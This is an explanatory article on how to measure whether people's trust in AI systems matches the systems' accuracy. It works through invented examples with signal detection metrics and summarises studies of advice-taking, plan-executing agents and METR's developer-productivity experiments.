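# Measuring calibrated trust in AI with task outcomes, surveys and behavioural traces

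## Trust, reliance and the three kinds of evidence

Calibrated trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that matches what an AI system can do. People who trust a system too much tend to accept its mistakes, and people who trust it too little tend to reject good advice and redo the work by hand. Evaluators have three kinds of evidence about how well trust matches the system: how well people do the task, what they say about their trust, and records of what they did with the system's output. The three often disagree, and researchers have added to the confusion by using "trust" to mean an opinion about a system, a willingness to depend on it, and the act of using it.

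### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the result is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. This definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) and is still among the most cited in research on AI, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). Uncertainty and possible loss matter because a person has no need to trust a calculator when they already know the answer, and no reason to trust or distrust a machine they don't depend on.

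Reliance is behaviour: using or following a system's output, whatever the person thinks of it.

A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust for a given task. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, but many people mean more than that by the word. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a trustworthy system should also be lawful and ethical, and a very accurate system could be neither. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can improve a system without its users noticing the improvement or believing in it.

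A person's trust in an AI system can differ greatly from their reliance on it. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company thinks the firm's claim-screening model is bad, but her manager makes her put every claim through it and leaves her no time to check them herself. She relies on the model completely despite having little trust in it. A retired radiologist who has read the trials of a program that reads mammograms may trust it highly, but he doesn't rely on it because he no longer sees patients. Anyone who inferred trust from usage records would wrongly conclude that the clerk trusts the model and the radiologist doesn't trust the program.

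Many other workers are in a similar position to the clerk. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a report from SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI in their jobs. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes a 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which found that use of AI was rising while trust in it fell. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them used the tools, or planned to, despite distrusting them. They may have good reason to do so even if nobody requires it, because a developer who tests everything the tool writes can benefit a lot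 from it without trusting it much.

### Operators and automated plants

The question of when to trust automation is older than modern computers, as Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues point out in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Their history of the research starts in the 1980s, when computerised decision aids spread and early studies found people following their advice even where it was clearly wrong. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how users' trust in such aids could come to match the aids' performance. Experiments in simulated process plants followed. In a typical one, a participant ran a small pasteurisation plant on a screen, could leave a pump to an automatic controller or work it by hand, and rated the automation along the way. Muir and Neville Moray found in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that operators' ratings rested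 mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. The plant studies already measured what operators felt separately from what they did.

Outside the laboratory, people have relied on automation both too much and too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

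Parasuraman and Riley named these failures in 1997, and researchers still use their terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. (They also used "abuse" for automating a job without considering the people who must do the rest of it, a failure by designers and managers.) They wrote that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, and a detector catches nearly every fault but also gives a false alarm on 1% of checks. Over 10,000 checks, the operator hears about 100 false alarms and one real one. An operator who starts ignoring the alarm will be right that it is nearly always false, but will miss the real fault.

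Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, so we can't tell from either term what the person felt. Parasuraman and Riley also defined "use" as the *voluntary* switching on or off of automation, which excludes the insurance clerk.

Lee and See's contribution was to identify trust as an attitude within a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a plant operator watches a controller hold the temperature steady for a month and forms a belief about how well it works. The belief makes her feel she can count on the controller, and this attitude is her trust. She therefore intends to leave it on for the next batch. When the batch comes she leaves it on, and this behaviour is reliance.

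Other factors affect each step from trust to reliance. An operator may trust the controller and still plan to run the batch by hand because she is even more confident in herself. She may plan to use the controller and then find that she has no time to engage it, or that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it, so studies have to measure how closely the two vary together.

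Definitions place trust at different links in the chain. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention, and some writers have defined it as the risky act itself. Lee and See make a good case against the behavioural definition. Workload, self-confidence and situation awareness also change what operators do, so a researcher who treats behaviour as trust would count the effects of all three as trust, and would conclude that the insurance clerk trusts the model even though she despises it.

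Reliance also affects trust, because people often learn about a system by using it. An operator who is running the pump by hand cannot see what the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust does not fully recover after automation improves. Advice is different because a person can read a recommendation even if she then rejects it, but she will learn whether it was right only if somebody later tells her the answer.

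### The objection that people can only rely on machines

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of "trust" in AI. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting people means relying on their good will, as distinct from their "dependable habits" (quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, 2025). The same paper gives the example of a burglar who counts on a woman keeping to her usual pattern, and so relies on her without trusting her. Richard Holton distinguishes trust from reliance by whether people feel betrayed or merely disappointed when things go wrong. By that test, as *Trusting social robots* points out, a person clearing the gutters relies on the ladder but doesn't trust it.

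*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this point to AI. In Ryan's analysis, a person who trusts someone to do something is confident that they will do it, believes them competent, is vulnerable to what they do, could feel betrayed by them, and believes they are motivated by good will or a sense of commitment. Ryan argues that AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but not those of betrayal and motive, because it has no feelings and nobody can hold it responsible. He concludes that people can only rely on AI, which means predicting that it will work. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI takes responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) use the same distinction in *Honesty and Its Limits*. They tie honesty to trust rather than mere reliance, and conclude that only systems we can appropriately treat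 as persons can be honest.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp disagree. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its function. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that on their view good will adds to trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it. *Trustworthy AI*, a response to critics of the view, describes the philosopher Song's objection that it would make it possible for an AI to betray us, which she considers unwelcome.

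Researchers can measure trust in AI whoever is right. Everett and colleagues distinguish whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as if it could. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". Ryan also accepts that a person can expect an AI system to perform and will suffer if it doesn't, and these conditions are very nearly Lee and See's definition of trust. A strict philosopher could rename the trust rating a "rating of expected performance" without changing any of the numbers.

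Two cautions do follow from the debate. First, some questionnaires ask whether a system is sincere or means well, and accuracy figures cannot show whether the answers are correct. Second, the two fields use "reliance" differently. Ryan includes the confident expectation, which is an attitude, whereas Lee and See mean only the behaviour. So a philosopher who says people merely rely on AI isn't denying that they have an attitude towards it worth asking about.

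### One reviewer and 100 cases

An invented case illustrates each kind of evidence. A reviewer in a housing office approves or rejects 100 applications for a rent subsidy. An AI system reads each file and recommends a decision, which the reviewer can follow or overrule. Later, a panel of specialists examines all the files without time pressure and determines the right decisions. These are the ground truth used to score both the AI and the reviewer. The AI was right on 80 cases and wrong on 20.

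A task outcome is a measured result of the work, such as the hours the reviewer took or how often her decisions agree with the panel's. Suppose they agree on 84 of the 100 cases. A trust rating is her answer to a question about her trust. She picks 5 when asked how far she trusts the recommendations on a scale from 1 to 7. A behavioural trace is a record of what she did. The office's software shows that she followed 90 recommendations and overruled 10, and it could also show how often she opened the applicant's documents before deciding.

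Putting the trace beside the panel's answers sorts the cases like this:

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed the AI (90) | 77 | 13 |
| Reviewer overruled the AI (10) | 3 | 7 |

Her 84 correct decisions are the 77 cases where she followed good advice and the 7 where she overruled bad advice. She did slightly better than the AI would have done alone, but she accepted 13 of its 20 mistakes. Her correct decisions can be counted this way only because the questions are yes-or-no, so overruling a wrong answer always produces the right one, whereas a programmer who rejects faulty code still has to write code that works.

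Saying that a reviewer "followed" a recommendation can mislead, because the software records only that the reviewer's decision matched it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that such a record cannot separate a person whom the AI swayed from one who would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers often go further and infer that the person trusted the AI, which is even harder to justify. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise studies of coding assistants for treating a high rate of accepted suggestions as trust. Employees of companies that want more people to use such tools co-wrote some of those studies. Baltes and colleagues argue that factors other than trust, including time pressure, the kind of task and the consequences of a mistake, can change how much a programmer accepts.

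### What makes a system complex

The housing office's AI is about as simple as these systems get. Lee and See thought trust matters most when a system is too complicated for its users to fully understand, because they then need something other than understanding to guide them. Complexity also creates three practical difficulties for anyone measuring trust.

Accuracy varies with the task. Suppose 60 of 100 applications are routine and 40 involve something unusual, such as income from abroad. If the AI is right on 57 of the routine applications and 23 of the unusual ones, its accuracy is 80% overall, but 95% on the routine applications and 57.5% on the rest. A reviewer who gave every decision the trust that an 80% record deserves would trust the AI too little on the routine applications and far too much on the unusual ones.

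Checking can also take a long time. If it takes twenty minutes to verify a recommendation from the original documents, verifying all 100 takes more than 33 hours, and the reviewer might as well work without the AI. She has to choose what to check, partly based on trust. Output that is nearly right makes the choice harder. ADTmag reports that developers' main complaint about AI tools was code that looks plausible, and even compiles, yet wastes their time.

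Some AI systems act in many steps. The housing AI, for example, might collect the applicant's payslips, work out the household income, apply the rules and send the decision letter. If each step goes right 95% of the time and errors at different steps are independent, all four go right only about 81% of the time. A reviewer who sees just the letter can't tell which step failed. The behavioural traces change too. Instead of 100 decisions to follow or overrule, there may be one approval at the start and an occasional interruption. Lee and See admitted that treating reliance as either on or off was a simplification even for the automation of their day. With the housing AI, a reviewer might approve the plan, check the income figure, ignore the payslips and stop the letter in a single case.

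## What calibrated trust means

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do, but this definition leaves open whether the match has to hold over the system's whole record or on each separate decision. A person can do perfectly by one of these standards and badly by the other.

### On average and case by case

Calibration on average compares two numbers:

calibration error = expected accuracy − actual accuracy

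If the housing reviewer expects the AI to be right on 90 of her 100 applications and it is right on 80, her error is +10 percentage points and she trusts it too much. If she expects 70, her error is −10 points and she trusts it too little. This calculation works only if she states her trust in the same units as the accuracy. She can't calculate her error from a rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, because no point on that scale corresponds to 80% accuracy.

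Many researchers work around this by comparing systems. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers and found that the most common test was whether people trusted a more accurate system more than a less accurate one. They point out that this is only a relative measure. People who rate their trust in a 90% accurate system at 6 and in a 60% accurate system at 5 have ranked the two correctly, but they may still trust both too much.

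Case-by-case calibration is a stricter standard. It requires a person to trust each correct recommendation and distrust each incorrect one, and researchers usually check this by looking at what the person did. Mehrotra and colleagues found both kinds of calibration called "appropriate trust" in the papers they reviewed. One definition they quote presents the two as if they were the same. Its first sentence describes a match between perceived and actual performance, and the next describes following correct recommendations but not incorrect ones.

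Three more reviewers work through the same 100 yes-or-no applications with the same AI, and they show how the two ideas differ. All three expect the AI to be right 80% of the time, so each is perfectly calibrated on average.

| Reviewer | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who can tell right answers from wrong | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
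| B, who follows 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| C, who always follows | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

B follows the AI 80% of the time because it is right 80% of the time. But she picks the 20 answers to reject at random, and on average 16 of them are right. She makes 68 correct decisions on average, by following 64 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. This is fewer than C, who doesn't try to judge the answers.

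The same calculation works for any AI that gives yes-or-no answers. If its accuracy is *a* and a reviewer follows a share *f* of its answers at random, she can expect to be right on a share *af* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) of the cases. With an accuracy of 0.8, that share is 0.2 + 0.6*f*, which is highest when she follows every answer. So a reviewer who can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones should follow them all, as C does, unless she would do better deciding for herself.

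How often people follow a system therefore can't show whether their trust is calibrated. A and B both follow the AI at a rate equal to its accuracy, yet A makes no mistakes and B makes 32. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that measured how far people's behaviour departed from an ideal. In one, participants looking for dangerous vehicles could hand images over to an automated aid, and the researchers calculated the best number to hand over. Handing over 18 was too many and 10 too few. This count measures how much people relied on the aid, but not whether they kept the right images for themselves.

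### Resolution and specificity

A person's trust can be more fine-grained than a single average without reflecting perfect knowledge of every case. Lee and See describe this with two further concepts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is low, large differences in the automation's capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode according to how well it works. A person with high temporal specificity changes their trust as the system's performance changes from moment to moment.

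The housing AI was right on 95% of the 60 routine applications and 57.5% of the 40 unusual ones, or 80% overall. A reviewer who expects 80% on both kinds has no calibration error on average, but she also has no resolution, because she doesn't distinguish between them. A second reviewer, who expects 95% and 57.5%, is right about both. A third, who expects 100% and 50%, also averages 80% and distinguishes the two kinds more sharply than the other reviewers, but she is wrong about both.

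Her case shows why resolution is no substitute for calibration. Some studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed measure "trust sensitivity", or how much a user's trust changes when the system's accuracy changes. The researchers who used that measure warned that people with very high sensitivity might be overreacting.

Even if the reviewer understood the two kinds of application perfectly, she would not reach A, because she would know that the AI is wrong on 17 of the 40 unusual applications but not which ones.

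### Separating discrimination from a habit of following

Two reviewers can accept the same number of the AI's mistakes for different reasons. One can't spot them, and the other can but rarely overrules the AI. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to spot mistakes from their willingness to overrule the AI.

It supposes that each recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations tend to look sounder than wrong ones, though the two overlap, and she follows any recommendation that looks sound enough to pass her threshold. Following a right recommendation is a hit, and following a wrong one is a false alarm. If H is the share of right recommendations she follows and F is the share of wrong ones, then

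sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures discrimination as the distance between the typical impression of a right recommendation and that of a wrong one. It is 0 for B, who follows 80% of both. Bias is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those two impressions, and a negative value means the reviewer leans towards following.

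Suppose reviewer D follows 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. H is 0.875 and F is 0.5, which convert to z-scores of 1.15 and 0. Her d′ is therefore about 1.15 and her c about −0.58. She can tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and she leans towards following.

Yet D makes 80 correct decisions (70 by following and 10 by overruling), as many as C. Her threshold leads her to overrule the AI on weak grounds, but she needs strong ones because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. With the same d′, the best threshold is at a c of ln(0.2/0.8)/d′, or about −1.2. There she would follow about 77 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so she would make about 82 correct decisions despite accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

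One of the two rates used to calculate D's d′ comes from only 20 wrong answers. If she had followed 8 of them, her d′ would be 1.40, and if she had followed 12, it would be 0.90. The formula gives no finite d′ for A, because z is infinite at 0 and at 1. A common correction adds half a case to each cell of the table, which gives A a d′ of about 4.5. But it also gives C a d′ of about 0.5, although she follows every answer, because there are more right answers than wrong ones.

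More seriously, a reviewer can score well without judging the AI at all. Someone who never reads the recommendations and gets 70% of the cases right on her own will agree with 70% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Her d′ is 1.05, nearly the same as D's. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to know how well people perform without the AI.

### An adviser that got worse and then recovered

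In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) built that comparison into an experiment at Paderborn University. Their 131 participants, some in a laboratory and some online, classified 216 images alone and, in a later session, classified images with advice from a supposed AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The AI was a mock-up that the researchers set to be right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images, 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Before the advice began, the researchers told one group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

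Peters and Scharlau used a Bayesian form of signal detection analysis, which gives a range of plausible values for d′ instead of a single figure. This helps when wrong advice is much rarer than right advice, because the estimates for wrong advice are then less certain. They applied d′ to how people classified the images, not to whether people followed the advice, so it measures how well people told, for example, real pictures from fake ones. They also calculated how much d′ changed when people had advice. When the advice is right, people will improve whether they rely on it indiscriminately or appropriately. When it is wrong, those who rely on it indiscriminately will get worse, while those who rely on it appropriately will stay about the same.

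Participants fell between the two. Their average d′ was 0.95 alone and 1.83 with advice, but the 1.83 combines 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. Their answers agreed with 85.5% of the right advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice. Telling participants to be cautious made almost no difference. The cautioned group's d′ fell slightly less with wrong advice (by 0.64, against 0.68) and rose slightly less with right advice (by 1.4, against 1.5).

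Participants also rated their trust five times along the way. The ratings hardly moved when accuracy first slipped from 90% to 75%. They fell once it had dropped to 60% and then 45%, and they stayed down after it had returned to 90%. Performance recovered completely, with a d′ of about 2.0 before the bad phase, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. (The paper's abstract has trust increasing after the decline. This seems to be a slip, because the results, discussion and conclusion all report a fall. So does Peters in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from the research centre behind the study, where he says that participants trusted the AI "less and less".)

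In Lee and See's terms, the ratings had poor temporal specificity. They stayed the same after a small decline in accuracy, fell after a large one, and did not rise when accuracy recovered. But I hesitate to call the participants unreasonable, because they had seen the adviser's accuracy halve for no visible reason.

 It could easily have happened again, and a rating that allowed for this would be lower than the current accuracy alone deserved.

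### Judging by the outcome or by the information

Suppose the housing AI improves until it is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer follows it on an application where it is wrong but nothing in the file looks odd. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the usual outcome-based rule that accepting an incorrect recommendation is over-reliance and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. By this rule, she has over-relied. If she follows all 100 recommendations, she will accept all five mistakes and her over-reliance rate will be 100%, even if no other policy available to her would have done better.

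The rule has advantages. An evaluator who uses it needs only the decisions and the ground truth. A family wrongly refused a subsidy loses the same money whatever the reviewer could have known. Judging reviewers by the information they had can also excuse one who barely looked and can therefore truthfully say she saw nothing odd.

Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, doubt that anyone could meet the outcome standard where it matters. A person who knew enough to rely on an AI only when it was right might not need the AI, and would face none of the uncertainty that trust requires. They therefore regard full appropriate reliance as more of a theoretical aim.

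*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separates this from the person's difficulty in telling situations apart and forming accurate beliefs about them. The framework compares people's results with what a rational decision-maker could expect to achieve on the same task with the same information. It then divides the shortfall into a loss from relying too much or too little and a loss from failing to tell situations apart.

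In the earlier example, the AI is right on 80 of 100 applications. Suppose the payslips in 20 of the 100 files don't match the AI's income figure. The AI is wrong on 15 of those 20 files and on 5 of the other 80, where nothing in the file reveals the mistake. A rational reviewer overrules the AI on the 20 mismatched files, follows it on the rest, and makes 90 correct decisions.

A real reviewer overrules only 12 recommendations, 8 of them wrong, and makes 84 correct decisions. If she had picked all 12 from the mismatched files, she could have expected to catch 9 mistakes and make 86 correct decisions. She falls 6 correct decisions short of the ideal, 4 because she overrules too seldom and 2 because she overrules recommendations on the wrong files. Telling her to overrule more often might recover the 4, but recovering the other 2 depends on her looking at the payslips.

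The rational reviewer accepts 5 of the AI's 20 mistakes, so her over-reliance rate under the outcome rule is 25%, even though her reasoning is flawless.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to establish what information the reviewer had and how much it was worth. Experimenters can often arrange this, but an office manager usually can't. It is also unclear whether information counts as available when it takes effort to get. If checking a file takes 20 minutes and the AI is wrong in one file out of 20, a reviewer will spend nearly seven hours checking for each mistake she finds. Whether she should have checked depends on how much harm a mistake does.

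Still, the information standard is the better test of calibrated trust. It makes little sense to say that a reviewer trusted the AI too much when nobody in her position could have known to trust it less. Outcome rates better measure the harm that she and the AI do together, and an office may have good reason to act on them even if her trust is well calibrated.

### Trusting the plan and trusting its execution

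An agent that works in several steps gives people more than one thing to trust. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured trust separately for two stages of such an agent's work. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far behind today's, so its error rates matter less here than how people responded to them.

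The 248 participants worked on six tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's initial plans were flawed for the first three tasks and correct for the other three. He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan.

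At each stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. They counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant said yes to a plan graded 5 or no to a plan graded lower. They counted trust in the execution as calibrated if the participant said yes to a correct result or no to a wrong one.

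Trust was calibrated for 50% of plans and 64% of executions. Half of the initial plans were correct, so a participant who trusted every plan would also have scored 50% on plans. In the group that could not change anything, the scores for each task imply that participants trusted about 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.06, so as a group they were hardly better than reviewer C at telling good plans from bad.

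For the trip to Japan, 81% of participants in the same group had calibrated trust in the plan, which was correct, but only 37% had calibrated trust in the execution. The agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and it produced a correct result only 6% of the time. At least 57% of participants must therefore have trusted a wrong result, which an evaluator who asked only about the plan would have missed.

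The credit card task exposes a weakness in the measure. The plan got a grade of 3, so participants who trusted it counted as miscalibrated, and only 21% of this group scored as calibrated. But the question was whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, and it did 78% of the time. Many participants who trusted the plan had predicted the result well but counted as miscalibrated because the plan was untidy.

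Involving people did not improve their calibration. Calibrated trust averaged 50% or 51% for plans in all four groups, and 64% to 66% for executions. Participants who could edit plans slightly improved the flawed one for exchanging currency, but they made the correct ones worse. Letting people correct the agent's actions raised the share of correct results for the trip from 6% to 23%, but calibrated trust in those results only rose from 37% to 38%. He and colleagues think calibration probably did not improve because the plans looked plausible whether or not they were right. The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they looked nice and left no room for improvement.

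## What task outcomes show about trust

People who trust an AI system about as much as it deserves should do better work with it than people who trust it far too much or too little, so evaluators often take good results as a sign of well-placed trust. But results also depend on the AI's accuracy and the users' own skill, so they can change for reasons unrelated to trust.

### Accuracy, time, quality and gain

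Evaluators mostly use four measures of the work. They differ in what they need by way of ground truth and comparison.

| Measure | Ground truth | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of person and AI together | The right answer to every case | The person alone, to show that the AI helped |
| Time taken | None for the time itself, but some check that the work is equally good | Similar tasks done without the AI |
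| Quality of the work | Tests, or the judgement of experts | Similar work done without the AI |
| Gain over the better of the two alone | The right answer to every case | Both the person alone and the AI alone |

The housing reviewer made 84 correct decisions with an AI that was right on 80 applications. If she would have made 70 correct decisions alone, the AI helped her make 14 more, and together they got 4 more right than the AI did alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. The gain of 4 over the AI comes from only ten decisions, in which she overruled it and was right 7 times and wrong 3 times. If she had tossed a coin for those ten, she would still have had about a 17% chance of getting at least 7 right.

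*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* presents over-reliance and under-reliance as the ways people fail to reach complementary performance. Even people whose trust is well calibrated can fail to reach it if they know nothing that the AI doesn't.

Measurements of quality depend heavily on who or what judges the work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, reports in *Notes*, its list of research updates, that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. If a programmer rejected half of an AI's test-passing code, and it was exactly the half that the maintainers would have rejected, an evaluator who took the tests as ground truth would calculate an under-reliance rate of 50%, while one who used the maintainers' judgement would calculate 0%.

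Evaluators need to choose the comparison as carefully as the ground truth. The first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages of the same decision, so the researchers could see whether the explanation improved the decision or only made people more confident in it. An evaluator who compares people with no AI to people given both a prediction and an explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

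### The parts of joint accuracy

Joint accuracy depends on the AI's accuracy, on how often the person follows right and wrong advice, and on how well she does after rejecting it:

joint accuracy = *a*H + *a*(1 − H)*p* + (1 − *a*)(1 − F)*q*

As before, *a* is the AI's accuracy, H is the share of right recommendations the person follows, and F is the share of wrong recommendations she follows. Her own accuracy is *p* after she rejects right advice and *q* after she rejects wrong advice. She follows right advice in *a*H of cases, rejects right advice but still finds a right answer in *a*(1 − H)*p* of cases, and replaces wrong advice with a right answer in (1 − *a*)(1 − F)*q* of cases. Following wrong advice adds no right answers.

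On yes-or-no questions, *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, so the formula reduces to *a*H + (1 − *a*)(1 − F). Reviewer C follows all 80 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, reviewer D follows 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and a third reviewer follows 60 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. All three score 0.8. A fourth reviewer, who never looks at the recommendations and gets 80% of the cases right alone, also scores 0.8. A manager who saw only the scores couldn't tell which of the four trusted the AI.

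Reviewers A and B followed the AI equally often but got very different scores. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how much such scores can vary. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their joint accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%. The range shrinks as people follow the AI more often. With the housing AI, a reviewer who follows 80 recommendations could score between 60 and 100, and one who follows 90 could score between 70 and 90.

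The score can also change while reliance stays the same. If the housing AI improves to 90% accuracy and D keeps following the same shares of right and wrong answers, her score rises from 80 to about 84. She is no better at judging the AI, and she now scores lower than the AI would alone.

When a task has many possible answers, the outcome also depends on the person's own skill. Suppose two programmers use a coding assistant that is right 80% of the time, and both follow 87.5% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. When they reject its code and write their own, one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 90%. Their accuracies with the assistant are then 82% and 88%. The whole difference comes from programming skill, but an evaluator could easily mistake it for better judgement of the AI.

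Evaluators can learn more by recording what people would have answered before they see the advice. If people never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with, then on yes-or-no questions

joint accuracy = accuracy alone + wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

The housing reviewer's 84 right answers could be 70 that she got right at first, plus 21 mistakes that she corrected on the AI's advice, minus 7 right answers that she gave up for bad advice. In that case, 62 of the 90 recommendations she "followed" only agreed with what she had already decided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out such agreement and counts over-reliance only where a person drops a right answer for wrong advice. By that definition, the reviewer over-relied in 7 of the 14 cases where she could have, instead of 13 of the 20 where the advice was wrong.

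### An experiment with developers in early 2025

The best-known experiment on task completion time is Becker, Rush and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), conducted for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that are now long out of date.

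Becker and colleagues had the developers define each task before the coin toss because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and both can go up when a developer writes wordier code or splits a job into smaller pieces. In this experiment, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on the tasks where they could use AI, yet those tasks took longer.

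| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but afterwards they believed it had taken about 80. Because belief and result are in the same units, this is a rare case where one can calculate a calibration error for people's trust in a tool at work. The error is 39 percentage points, and many hours of use had hardly reduced it. The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer, even though they wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't.

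Becker and colleagues found that the developers kept fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. But they misjudged how much time they would save by asking for the code. An evaluator who looked only at how often they accepted suggestions would probably have called them cautious.

The time measurements couldn't explain the slowdown, so Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, noting what the developer was doing about every ten seconds. They discarded recordings with technical faults or cheating, and those whose length differed from the developer's own report by more than 20%. This left 84 hours covering 74 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it,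 and a slightly larger share with no visible activity. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%.

The researchers also used the recordings to check the comparison. Developers used AI in 83.6% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and the researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. If many developers had secretly used AI on the tasks where it was barred, the experiment would have compared two sets of tasks done with AI.

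Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was over-optimism about AI. The others were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, the AI's frequent mistakes, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They warned that this part of the analysis was speculative, since 16 developers and 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations separately.

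Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which makes their trust in it harder to judge. A person may sensibly choose a slower tool because it is less tiring. That would be a good reason to use the tool, but not to believe that it saved time.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported problems with it. The experiment covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The data are compatible with both a large time saving and a small loss.

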